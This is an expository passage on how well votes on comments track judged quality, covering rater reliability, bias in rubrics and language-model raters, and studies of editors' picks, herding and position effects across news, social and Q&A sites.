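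Averaging several raters' scores reduces the noise. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). On the criterion with checkable requirements, Mukherjee's human raters correlated with each other at 0.474, so the average of three has a reliability of 0.73. The models correlated with one person at 0.418. The two formulas predict a correlation of 0.519 with the average of three people, which is what Mukherjee and colleagues found. The correlation was higher because the average is a less noisy target, not because the models judged better.

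Averaging can make even a very noisy measure much more reliable. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), annotators said whether they would recommend that a friend use an argument in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. Their average agreement was 0.12, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.83 when they judged which side an argument was on. Ten people judged each argument, so if we treat 0.12 as the reliability of one annotator, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.58.

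The correction works only for random errors that are unrelated across the two measures. If voters and raters both mark down comments in the same dialect, their shared prejudice raises the observed correlation, and dividing by 0.75 would exaggerate it further. A model's agreement with itself is also a poor estimate of its reliability, because the model repeats its biases on every run.

### Whose quality?

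A more basic objection is that every rubric reflects somebody's values. The Discourse Quality Index gives higher scores for compromise, so a commenter who says the state must never torture anyone, and offers no middle ground, gets a 0 for constructive politics. AQuA lowers the score for sarcasm, so the joke about government waste would probably lose points. Facebook's scale puts aggressive language in the same category as spam, which disadvantages people who have reason to be angry.

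Language models penalize some texts for reasons unrelated to merit, and dialect is the clearest case. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models rated the dialect versions angrier and less professional, and 18 rated them more toxic. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training, also matched human preferences less well on texts in African American dialect.

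Human raters are a particular group of people too. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) surveys datasets of rated arguments. About 3,900 crowd workers, all from the United States, rated one dataset, and seven experts in computational linguistics and information retrieval rated part of another. Neither group represents the members of a Brazilian football forum, for example.

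Publishing a rubric lets people challenge its criteria, as defenders of rubrics argue, but it exposes only what the designers wrote down. None of the models in Törnberg's test had instructions to mark down a dialect, so publishing those instructions would not have revealed any bias against one.

Another reply is to use several judges, which removes individual quirks but not biases that the judges share, and Törnberg's 19 models came from nine organisations. Human judges from different backgrounds are a better safeguard, provided that minority views still count when their answers are combined. AQuA's crowd workers came from a range of backgrounds, but a majority vote settled each label. If three of the nine workers understood a comment's dialect or humour and found it enriching, but the other six didn't, the label would still be "not enriching".

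Communities could also set their own rubrics. Shizgal and colleagues tested something similar by having a model draw up criteria from the Israeli transcripts. The criteria included local concerns such as how efficiently the chair ran the meeting, and the six judging models' scores agreed more when these criteria were used, with an alpha of 0.57 to 0.58 instead of 0.40. But the new scores were hardly closer to a separate model's overall judgement of the same meetings, and nobody asked the participants whether they endorsed the criteria. A community might also choose bad criteria. If a partisan forum defines quality as loyalty, its rubric will favour loyal comments, as its votes already do.

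Designers can test for some biases by changing one feature that shouldn't matter and checking whether the score changes. Törnberg did this with dialect. Yue did it by rewriting "you" in the third person, which removed two thirds of Haiku's false rise in toxicity. The test works only once people agree on which features shouldn't matter. Most would probably agree that dialect shouldn't, but they would disagree about anger.

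## How closely votes match judged quality

If votes measured merit well, the most upvoted comments would mostly be those a careful judge would choose. Researchers have tested this at newspapers, on social networks and on question-and-answer sites, and their results range from 17% overlap to 92% agreement. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers defined quality and what they compared the votes with.

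### Editors and readers at *Der Standard*

Böwing and Gildersleve compared the editors' picks in each of 1,511 discussions at *Der Standard* with an equal number of the most upvoted comments from the same discussion.

They measured the overlap with *Jaccard similarity*:

Jaccard similarity = comments on both lists ÷ comments on at least one list

Suppose editors pick comments A, B and C, and readers give the most upvotes to A, B and D. The lists share two of the four different comments that appear on them, so the similarity is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Readers favoured two thirds of the editors' picks, but the similarity is lower because C and D both count as mismatches. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

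The average similarity was 59.5% for upvotes and 54.8% for net votes. The upvote average means that the readers' lists contained between 60% and 75% of the editors' picks. The share would be 75% if every discussion had the same similarity, and 60% if the lists matched completely in some discussions and not at all in the others.

Two lists of three comments chosen at random would agree far less, with an average similarity of about 2% in a discussion of 79 comments, the median for the newspaper.

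However, the editors and readers did not choose independently. The newspaper pins its picks at the top of the page, where more people see and can upvote them. Editors may also notice a comment that already has many votes more easily than one with few votes far down a long page. Both effects would raise the overlap even if editors and readers had quite different tastes.

On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes earlier research in which acceptance led people to vote for that answer over an alternative that had scored at least as high.

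The lower figure for net votes fits this explanation, since extra exposure brings downvotes as well as upvotes. The figure could also be lower because editors are willing to pick comments that many readers dislike. A cleaner test would count only the votes each comment had before an editor pinned it.

Journalists preferred positive, timely and complex comments and direct responses, whereas readers preferred comments that resembled the article's content and came from authors whom Böwing and Gildersleve call elite. Some of those authors may have become prominent by writing good comments, but a newcomer who writes an equally good comment probably gets fewer votes.

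The editors' preferences aren't a pure measure of merit either. Editors probably choose many of their picks early in a discussion, which would favour early comments even when later ones are better.

### What different orderings put first

Picks and top-voted comments are only a few of the comments on a page. To compare whole orderings, Böwing and Gildersleve devised the Feature-Oriented Ranking Utility Metric (FORUM), which scores an ordering by how strongly it favours a chosen feature, such as positive sentiment, near the top.

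Suppose the comments in a discussion average 0.5 on a measure of *lexical diversity* (how varied their vocabulary is). If the first ten comments average 0.6 under one sort order and 0.4 under another, the first order favours varied vocabulary and the second works against it. Someone who reads only the first ten would get a different impression of the discussion from each order, even though the full set of comments is the same.

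Böwing and Gildersleve compared 66 orderings in this way. The first ten comments differed dramatically between orderings in sentiment, relevance to the article, lexical diversity and readability. A newspaper that chooses a default sort therefore also chooses the tone and difficulty of the discussion most readers see, even if it never pins or removes a comment.

The advantage of FORUM is that nobody has to decide first which comments are good. An editor who wants a more positive discussion and one who wants a more relevant discussion can use the same scores to choose different ways to sort the comments. The disadvantage is that software can measure sentiment and vocabulary much more easily than whether a comment is true.

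Sorting comments by the upvotes a model predicted for them also brought lexically richer comments to the top. Journalists preferred complex comments, so ranking only for popularity moved the page closer to their preferences in at least this respect. This is some evidence against the view that popularity drives out substance.

A predicted vote count may do better here than the real count because the prediction leaves out some of the luck in who saw a comment. Still, a varied vocabulary is only loosely connected to quality, since people can also use many different words to say something false.

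### Why *The New York Times* had less overlap

*The comment gap* (Juarez Miro, 2022) found much less agreement at *The New York Times*. The newspaper shows comments chosen by its editors in one tab (NYT Picks) and the comments with the most upvotes in another (Reader Picks). In 40 articles about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court, only 17.2% of the selected comments appeared in both tabs.

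| | *Der Standard* | *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,511 discussions | 40 articles about one nomination |
| Readers' list | As many comments as editors picked | Ten most upvoted comments per article |
| Where the picks appear | Pinned above other comments | In a separate tab |
| Overlap | 59.5% | 17.2% |

Part of the difference comes from the lengths of the lists. The sample had 563 NYT Picks, or about 14 per article, and 400 Reader Picks. Even if every Reader Pick had also been an NYT Pick, only 71% of the NYT Picks (400 of 563) would have been on both lists. At *Der Standard*, where the lists were equally long, the maximum overlap was 100%.

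Agreement was also higher among the comments that readers liked best. Of the readers' top three comments on each article, all three were NYT Picks in 11 articles, two in six, one in 12, and none in 11. In total, editors had picked 57 of these 120 comments at the top of the Reader Picks tab, or 48%.

The number of comments probably matters too. The *Times* offers both tabs only when an article has a lot of comments. If a discussion has 50 good comments and two people each choose ten, their lists may be very different even if they barely disagree about any comment. Low overlap between two short lists is therefore weak evidence that readers upvote bad comments.

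The *Times* editors' picks also differed from the top-voted comments because the editors wanted a range of views, which voting can't ensure. Juarez Miro found that journalists preferred conciliatory, articulate and diverse comments, while readers favored confrontational, direct ones that agreed with each other. Most of the top-voted comments shared a liberal outlook, while the NYT Picks included praise for Donald Trump and criticism of the Democrats, which were unpopular with the readers who voted on comments.

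Diversity is a property of a whole list. An editor who already has five good comments against Kavanaugh may choose a slightly worse one in his favour, because a sixth comment against him would add little. Votes are counted separately for each comment, so if most voters are on one side, comments from that side can fill all ten places. The editors' choices would then differ from the top-voted comments because the editors wanted a different mixture, not necessarily because they thought the sixth comment was bad.

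The tabs may also have reduced the influence of picks on votes, since picks don't automatically appear above other comments. Juarez Miro takes the gap as evidence against a feedback loop between the two lists, but notes that a proper test would need the newspaper's internal data on when it picked each comment.

The topic was unusually divisive, especially after Christine Blasey Ford accused Kavanaugh of sexual assault, and may not represent most of the newspaper's discussions. Rajadesingan, in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, found that the *Times* opened more articles to comments when it began using AI to help moderate them, but that the increase was smaller for contentious social issues. The two newspapers' figures might be much closer if the comparison used equally long lists and a normal range of topics.

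### Facebook's experiment

To learn whether readers would be better off without votes, researchers have to show similar readers the same discussion in different orders, because comparing lists can't answer that question. Berry and Taylor did this on large public Facebook pages in the summer of 2016 and reported the results in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*.

Facebook randomly assigned a default comment order to each viewer-post pair in the test. Half the pairs got the most recent comments first, and the other half got comments ranked by social feedback, meaning other viewers' reactions, such as likes. The test covered 45.4 million pairs, with 25.9 million viewers and 6.7 million posts.

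Berry and Taylor randomised the pairs, so viewers of the same post could see its comments in different orders, and both rankings drew on similar collections of comments. If everyone had seen a given post's comments in the same order, the two orders would over time have led people to write different comments. Berry and Taylor couldn't then have told whether a ranking was good at finding the best comments or had just caused people to write better ones.

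The experiment's quality classifier scored the top comments from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.2 when the most recent comments came first and 0.45 with social feedback. The classifier used only a comment's text, so it wasn't just giving high scores to comments that already had likes. This is probably the best evidence that votes carry information about quality, because the experiment was very large and randomized.

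Viewers also liked more of the comments they saw under social feedback. They didn't write significantly more comments of their own, but the ones they wrote were 50% more likely to be high quality. (A rise from 20% to 30% would be a 50% increase in this sense.)

The ranking could have raised comment quality by attracting better commenters or by leading the same sort of people to write better comments. To find out which, Berry and Taylor looked at people who had written at least ten comments on public pages in the two weeks before the test, and grouped them by the average quality of those comments. Response quality rose in every group while the number of comments hardly changed, so the arrival of better commenters can't explain much of the improvement.

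Berry and Taylor think people treat the comments on display as a sign of how others behave there, and adjust to match. Simple copying explains the results less well, because although the best commenters wrote comments more similar to the ones they had seen, the worst quarter wrote less similar ones, and their quality still went up.

The improvement from 0.2 to 0.45 is less impressive than it looks, because the most recent comments on Facebook were a low baseline. People often post a comment containing only a friend's name to notify that friend. Other people have little reason to like these comments, and the classifier gives them low scores. Social feedback is useful for moving them down the page, but a simple filter could do the same.

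The raters' scores suggest the same thing. About 35% of the comments they rated counted as high quality, in a sample weighted towards the comments that people saw most. An average of 0.2 for the newest comments therefore looks low even for Facebook. We can't tell from the experiment how well likes separate a sound argument from a popular but mistaken one, which is much harder than separating either from a comment like "John Smith".

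The advantage of social feedback also grew as discussions approached 1,000 comments. In a small discussion, any order shows most of the comments, so ranking can't do much. Beyond 1,000 comments, the quality of the newest comments fell, possibly because popular posts attract more tagging, and the quality of the comments ranked by social feedback levelled off. Berry and Taylor suggest that some comments had collected so many likes that good new ones could no longer overtake them.

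They also treated the quality of a discussion as the sum of the quality of its comments, and acknowledged that this leaves out diversity of opinion. Ten thoughtful comments making the same point would score well on their measure, although the editors at the *Times* would probably have replaced several of them.

### Slashdot's qualified yes

Slashdot, a technology news site, gave votes a better chance of measuring quality by limiting who could vote and asking for reasons. In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) studied its system over two months in 2003. They asked whether it could separate good comments from bad quickly and consistently, and answered with "a qualified yes".

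Comments on Slashdot had scores from −1 to +5. Users in good standing occasionally received five moderation points, which they had to spend within three days. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by one, and the moderator had to choose a reason, such as "Insightful", "Funny" or "Troll". Other users, called meta-moderators, then rated some of these decisions as fair or unfair.

During the two months, Slashdot received 489,948 comments and its moderators made 293,608 decisions. Meta-moderators rated these decisions about 1.6 million times and agreed with them in 92% of the ratings. Agreement was higher for decisions to raise a comment's score (94%) than for decisions to lower it (77%).

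The 92% is hard to compare with the figures from the newspapers. Meta-moderators saw the moderator's decision and reason before they judged it, and many people will accept a decision as fair even if they wouldn't have made it themselves. They also belonged to the same community as the moderators, so their agreement shows that moderators followed shared norms, but outsiders with a rubric might have applied different ones. For example, a "Funny" point raised a comment's score as much as an "Insightful" one, so a joke could reach +5 while everyone agreed that the moderators had been fair.

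Moderation on Slashdot was also slow, and a slow ranking can become accurate only after most of the people who could have used it have left. More than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took about three hours or longer to get there, and by then users had written half of the comments in a typical discussion.

Mistakes also often went uncorrected. Among decisions that at least two thirds of meta-moderators considered unfair, only 34% of those that raised a score and 40% of those that lowered one were followed by a change in the opposite direction. Moderators were also more likely to overlook comments that came late, replied to other comments or started with low scores. They moderated 59% of comments in the first fifth of a discussion and 7% of those in the last fifth.

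The differences remained after Lampe and Resnick adjusted for comment length and the author's reputation on the site. Late comments might still deserve less attention because they repeat earlier ones. But moderators reversed only 12% of the unfair decisions to lower a late comment's score, compared with 33% for very early comments, so some good comments almost certainly kept low scores.

These results support voting in which votes are scarce and voters have earned them. They are weaker evidence about sites where anyone can upvote as many comments as they like. Reddit has offered something in between by letting people pay to give awards. *The Language of Approval* (2025) treats these awards as stronger endorsements than free upvotes, but it interprets both as community approval, not as a guarantee of accuracy or quality.

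### Question-and-answer sites

Votes should match quality relatively well on programming questions, since many voters can test an answer. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025), a study of code quality on Stack Overflow, concludes that the community seems to pay more attention to higher-quality solutions. It also finds that accepted answers tended to have higher scores than other answers, although acceptance can itself attract votes.

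Votes are a less reliable guide to quality when an answer's faults are hard to see. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* cites research in which scores, authors' reputations and acceptance marks misled users into using insecure code. Someone who runs code from an answer will soon notice if it crashes, but may upvote it without ever noticing that it lets an attacker read their database.

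Answerers with more expertise get only slightly more votes. In *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025), a 10% rise in an answerer's expertise in a skill was associated with 0.14% more votes. At that rate, someone with twice the expertise would get only about 1% more votes for an answer. The same 10% rise was associated with a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance of having the top-voted answer.

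Voters may still recognise good answers, and votes could be much more strongly related to an answer's quality than to the writer's expertise. An expert can write a careless answer. A less experienced programmer who decides to answer may have something useful to say, because people usually look at the existing answers before adding another.

Features of the text matter only a little. *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) examined 59,398 answers to 3,323 questions and compared each answer's usefulness with that of other answers to the same question. Longer answers and those with more links and code blocks did slightly better, while readability and lexical diversity hardly mattered. Usefulness was most strongly related to how early the answer arrived.

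A feature that works as a rough sign of quality in one community may be useless in another. For example, a varied vocabulary is probably a weaker sign of quality in an answer to a programming question than in a comment on the news. If the answer is one correct line of code, better prose won't improve it much.

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) had language models rank the answers to Stack Overflow questions, and the models sometimes preferred an answer other than the accepted one. The models may have seen Stack Overflow during training, which would tend to make them agree with the site, so the disagreements are probably not just copied from it. But the asker chooses the accepted answer, and both the asker and the model can be wrong.

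The same paper argues that Stack Overflow's scoring system favours men because they are more active and contribute more, not because their answers are better. This is mainly a problem when comparing people. Someone who writes 200 average answers can collect more total points than someone who writes ten excellent ones, even if voters judge every answer correctly.

### What written criteria miss

When votes and a rubric disagree, the cause may be a gap in the rubric rather than poor judgment by the voters. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture, using 2.8 million texts from seven fields. The data include votes on Stack Overflow and its mathematics counterpart, decisions to accept or reject work, and selections by experts.

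For each kind of decision, they used several methods to search for criteria that would predict it. A computer program checked the simple criteria, and a language model scored texts on the others. They then compared predictions based on these criteria with those of a model trained directly on the texts and the decisions. If the trained model predicted the decisions more accurately, there was a pattern common to people's decisions that the criteria did not capture.

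The trained model did better than the criteria in every field. The criteria missed 8% to 26% of the shared preference in the mathematics tasks and 8% to 28% in the software tasks. Across the dataset, community votes were the hardest preferences to put into words and expert selections were the easiest. The gap tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in the judgement (correlation 0.46).

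Unlike most rubrics, these criteria were chosen by the researchers to predict the decisions in question. A rubric written to encourage kindness or compromise would probably predict votes less well. Part of any disagreement between votes and such a rubric may therefore come from things that voters noticed but the rubric omits.

Human annotators judged that the gaps appeared when work was novel, clearly written and surprising, which are mostly good qualities. But votes can also reflect a shared taste for flattery or dislike of outsiders rather than merit, and a trained model could learn those patterns too. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove misleading influences such as the time of posting, but they don't claim to have proved that the remaining gap reflects unspoken knowledge.

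The finding about experts also helps explain why editors' picks and rubrics can seem more consistent than votes. If experts' choices are easier to describe, a rubric will reproduce them more accurately. That makes the experts more predictable and may make their decisions easier to defend, but it doesn't show that they are better judges.

### Why one site's figure doesn't apply to another

How closely votes match quality depends on who votes, what the alternative to voting is, and what people mean by quality. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is an extreme example of the effect of who votes. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 97.3% of its comments had no upvotes, and that 6.7 million comments had received only 1,084 downvotes in total. The agents followed a recurring routine that led them to comment but included no explicit instruction to upvote.

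Where Moltbook's agents did vote, the number of votes was almost uncorrelated with the number of words (0.06) and more strongly correlated with the number of comments (0.32). Word count is a poor measure of quality, so the first correlation doesn't prove that agents ignored quality when voting. But if nearly every comment has a score of zero, no formula can use the scores to rank comments well.

How closely votes match quality depends on how quality is defined, and on debate forums it can be defined as persuasion. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit community, people post an opinion for others to argue against and can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. *Change My View?* (2026) uses the delta as its measure of successful persuasion across 3,051 original posts and 293,297 comments. The paper distinguishes people who abandon their view from those who only revise it or concede a good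 point.

Someone who already agrees with a comment can upvote it but can't give it a delta, because it didn't change their mind. A comment that persuades the original poster might get few upvotes because it addresses a worry nobody else shares. Deltas are also an imperfect measure of quality, since misleading arguments can persuade people.

*Who has the last word?* (2019) applies a stricter idea from the theory of argument to Kialo, a debating site. An argument counts as justified if it has no successful rebuttal, so one that nobody replies to is justified automatically. The paper acknowledges that this greatly inflates the number of justified arguments. By this definition, votes and quality could disagree even if no voter made a mistake, because a popular comment might do worse than one that everyone ignored just by attracting more opponents.

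A site that wants to know how well its votes match judged quality has to test them. Lampe and Resnick suggested asking a random sample of users what score each comment in a sample should have had. The site could then check how often the votes had produced that score. The test would work best if the raters couldn't see the existing scores and the sample included plenty of comments with few or no votes.

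## How position, timing and earlier votes distort the count

When a site sorts comments by votes, the first few upvotes move a comment up the page, where more people read it and some of them upvote it, which moves it up further. Two equally good comments can end up with very different scores because one happened to get its first votes sooner.

In 2014, Stoddard looked at Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. The site's formula gave these articles roughly the same score, so the page they landed on depended mostly on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes. Those that started on the second and third pages finished with medians of 5 and 4, because few users look past the first page.

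Besides ranking comments by position, most sites display each comment's current score, which may sway how readers vote (herding). A site can try to adjust for how many people saw a comment, but that won't correct for any effect the displayed score had on their votes.

### Music Lab

The classic test of this loop is *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). On a website built for the study, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

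The researchers randomly assigned the participants who saw download counts to eight "worlds". Every world had the same songs, all starting with zero downloads, and participants saw only their own world's counts. The researchers could therefore compare eight outcomes from the same starting point, which a single comment thread doesn't allow. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among participants who saw no counts.

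They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much like a comment section sorted by votes.

In both versions, showing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. It also made success harder to predict, since a hit in one world could do poorly in another. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

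The counts seem to have worked mainly by directing attention. Stoddard cites a later analysis of the same data in which Krumme and colleagues found that social influence affected which songs people chose to listen to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

### Whether early mistakes last

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, lied to participants about which songs were popular. After a start-up period, they reversed the chart order, so that the least downloaded song appeared at the top with the highest count. For most of the songs, the false popularity became real over time.

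In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that such mistakes usually fade. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but by accident 95% of the first group choose A. If the next group give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd's choices, 55% of them will choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%. In the third group, 45% then choose A, and its lead continues to shrink. For A to stay ahead permanently, each new group would have to choose it at least as often as the people before them did.

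He tested this by splitting the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half and measuring how closely each half matched the songs' quality ranking. The table gives the average correlation across the eight worlds. The last row gives the correlation for samples of people who saw no counts, which is roughly the best match possible with that many downloads.

| | Songs in random order | Songs in order of popularity |
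|---|---|---|
| Earlier half of downloads | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Later half of downloads | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Later half, people who saw no counts | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete. That fits the first column, but in the second, which is more like a comment section, only about half of the gap had closed. One of the eight worlds in that version also moved away from the quality ranking. The upside-down chart gives his argument more support. The best song started at the bottom of that chart, but among later participants it beat the falsely promoted worst song by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and roughly matched it in the other (75 to 74).

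His argument also assumes that people can easily reach the unpopular options and that enough people keep arriving. Comment sections often meet neither condition. A comment near the bottom of a long thread may have almost no readers, and voting ends quickly. In Stoddard's data, more than 95% of articles had received over 90% of their eventual votes within 12 hours.

### When popularity helps

Popularity can also guide people to good things, and Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, used a simulation to find out when it does. An earlier version by Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) gives the details. Each item has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, and simulated users make a million choices per run, one at a time. With probability β, a user chooses by popularity. Otherwise the user chooses by quality, so an item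 of quality 0.8 is twice as likely to be picked as one of quality 0.4.

When users choose by popularity, an item's chances depend on its rank:

chance of choosing an item ∝ 1 ÷ rank^α

The number α measures how strongly users favor the top of the list. The top item is ten times as likely to be chosen as the tenth if α is 1, and 100 times as likely if α is 2.

The average quality of the chosen items is about 0.67 if every user chooses by quality, and 0.5, the same as picking at random, if every user chooses by popularity. The best results came from a mixture, with α at 1 and β at about 0.4. Users who choose by quality gradually push good items up the list, where users who choose by popularity find them.

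If α is too low, users who follow popularity spread almost evenly over the list and gain little from popularity. If α is too high, they crowd onto whatever is at the top before the other users have had time to sort the items, and items that rose by early luck stay there. Ciampaglia and colleagues describe the range in which popularity helps as narrow. Even at the best setting, about 60% of choices came from users who ignored popularity, which is probably a larger share than in most comment sections.

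More reliance on popularity always made the full popularity ranking reflect quality less accurately, even where it raised the average quality of what users chose. A popularity ranking could therefore help readers find something good to read while misleading anyone who treats the scores as measures of each comment's quality.

### What one false vote does

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment to isolate herding on a real news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no fake vote.

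When researchers gave a comment a fake upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it. If 5% of viewers would normally have upvoted the comment, 6.6% would do so after the fake vote. The effect accumulated, raising final ratings by 25% on average. A fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also prompted other readers to upvote the comment in its defence, and the two reactions cancelled out.

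That site sorted comments by time (Glenski and Weninger, 2016, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*), so a fake upvote couldn't move a comment up the page. The increase is therefore evidence of herding separate from any effect of position. Taylor (2013) reports in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the fake votes prompted more voting, but that some of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

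Herding also depended on the topic. MIT News reports that it occurred in stories on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern. A site correcting for herding would probably need a separate estimate for each topic.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit in 2013 and 2014, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Their software randomly gave each one an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. It recorded the score four days later, and they subtracted their own vote. Their results for downvotes were very different from those of the earlier experiment.

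| | Order on the page | After one fake upvote | After one fake downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik and colleagues | By time | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Comments, Glenski and Weninger | By votes | No significant change in the average | 37.4% lower |
| Posts, Glenski and Weninger | By votes | 11% higher | 5% lower |

The different sort orders are the most likely reason for the disagreement about downvotes. On the site sorted by time, a comment with an unfair downvote stayed in place, so readers who disagreed could still see it and correct the score. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default. Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a large thread, one downvote may have been enough to push a new comment out of view, in which case the people who would have defended it would never have seen it.

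This would also explain why upvotes did so little for Reddit comments. The software always picked the newest comment on a fast-rising post. At that stage the comment was probably already among the 200 on display, so an upvote couldn't make it much more visible, though a downvote could hide it. But Glenski and Weninger didn't record where each comment was on the page, so they couldn't test this explanation.

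Other differences between the sites may have mattered too. The site in the earlier experiment let users name friends, who may have defended each other, while Reddit had almost no friendship links. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the earlier site's users were generally inclined to be positive.

The size of the 37.4% drop is also uncertain. Most Reddit comments get no votes and a few get thousands, so a small number of comments largely determine the averages. The three groups of comments should have been about the same size, but 35,704 comments got an upvote and only 28,952 got no vote, a difference far too large to be chance. If comments went missing from the data for reasons connected to their scores, the comparison would be biased. The post experiment doesn't have this problem, and it also found that a downvote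 lowered scores, though by much less.

### Position changes what people read

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested position separately from quality by rotating screenshots of ten posts from Reddit's r/popular feed, so that each post appeared at every rank for some of the 585 participants. Participants chose up to three posts they would like to read more about, then rated six for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and did this for three sets of posts. About half of them could see the numbers of upvotes and comments.

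Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 cut its odds of selection (the chance that it was chosen divided by the chance that it wasn't) by about 40%. Participants chose the top post on 36% of the screens they saw and the tenth post on 24%, which are odds of 0.56 and 0.32. Only 4.6% of participants named position as a factor in their choices.

A post's rank didn't noticeably change how people rated its quality, relevance or trustworthiness. This fits the Music Lab finding that popularity changed what people listened to more than what they thought of the songs. It also helps when correcting vote counts, because adjusting for the number of readers is much easier than undoing a change in their judgement.

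Participants' choices and ratings showed no detectable change when vote counts were visible. This seems to conflict with the herding experiments, but every post on r/popular is already popular, so the counts did little to distinguish one from another. A reader probably learns less from a change from 20,000 upvotes to 30,000 than from a change from zero to one. Participants also said what they would like to read instead of voting. A real feed is much longer than ten posts, so position would probably matter more there.

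A comment's position affects its votes even on sites that don't sort by votes. Risch and Krestel (2020), in *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, studied 61 million comments on *The Guardian*'s website, which sorted them by time. Earlier comments still got more upvotes and replies on average. Most readers opened only the first page, which showed the oldest comments by default. Early comments therefore had an advantage without any feedback loop between votes and position.

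To remove that advantage, Risch and Krestel took the first ten comments on each article and calculated each comment's share of their total upvotes. They then compared each comment only with others in the same position. For example, a third comment with 20% of the upvotes did well if third comments on other articles averaged less than that. This method also stops popular articles from dominating the results. But a comment's share still depends on the other nine, so a good comment looks worse when the others are also good.

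On politics articles, the comments that scored highest on this measure averaged 76 words, compared with 44 for the lowest. The highest-scoring comments were less often neutral in tone (7% against 23%) and more often negative (46% against 30%), but about equally readable. They also mentioned the Labour party more and the Conservatives less. In a survey after the 2017 election, 73% of *Guardian* readers said they had voted Labour and 8% Conservative, so the corrected scores probably still partly reflected party loyalty.

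### Correcting for exposure

If a site records how many people saw each comment, the simplest correction is to divide upvotes by viewers. A comment with 50 upvotes from 1,000 viewers has a rate of 5%, and one with 16 upvotes from 200 viewers has a rate of 8%. The second comment did better with the people who saw it, despite having fewer upvotes.

Small samples are still a problem. The Wilson interval is 5.0% to 12.6% for the second comment and 3.8% to 6.5% for the first. These ranges overlap, so the second comment's higher rate may be luck. A sensible site would show it to more people before deciding which comment is better. Giving less popular items more exposure may also be fairer to the people who make them. *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers* (2023) describes a simulation in which slightly raising the visibility of less popular creators gave most of the better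 ones a higher chance of a fair result, but left the worst slightly worse off.

The harder problem is counting viewers. A site knows how many people loaded a page, but not how many of them read the comment at the bottom. Outside researchers usually don't know even the first number. Stoddard got around this by recording the position and votes of articles on Hacker News and several Reddit communities every ten minutes for about two weeks. His model treats the votes an article gets in each interval as random, around an average of

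expected votes = position effect × quality × age effect × effect of the displayed score

The method works because the same article appears at different positions over time. Suppose article A gets 12 votes in ten minutes at position 10, and later gets six in ten minutes at position 20. If nothing else has changed, an article at position 20 gets votes at half the rate it would at position 10. Article B gets nine votes in ten minutes at position 20, so we would expect it to get 18 at position 10, which makes it one and a half times as good as A. Stoddard's regression combines all of these comparisons to find the values that best fit the data.

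He tested the method on Music Lab. Using only the eight worlds where people saw download counts and songs ordered by popularity, he estimated how many downloads each song would get from people who saw the songs in random order without counts. The estimates were too low overall, but the songs' relative popularity was very close to the real results.

On the real sites, popularity tracked this kind of quality better than he had expected. The correlation between an article's estimated quality and its final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and 0.54 to 0.75 in the Reddit communities, compared with 0.57 for Music Lab. Mediocre articles rarely became the most popular, and few high-quality ones ended with low scores.

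These correlations are probably somewhat too high. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that made up the scores, so an article that got a lucky burst of votes would look better on both measures. The regression also couldn't cleanly separate the effect of position from herding. In two Reddit communities, the full model implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, so he dropped the effect of the displayed score from the model for those communities.

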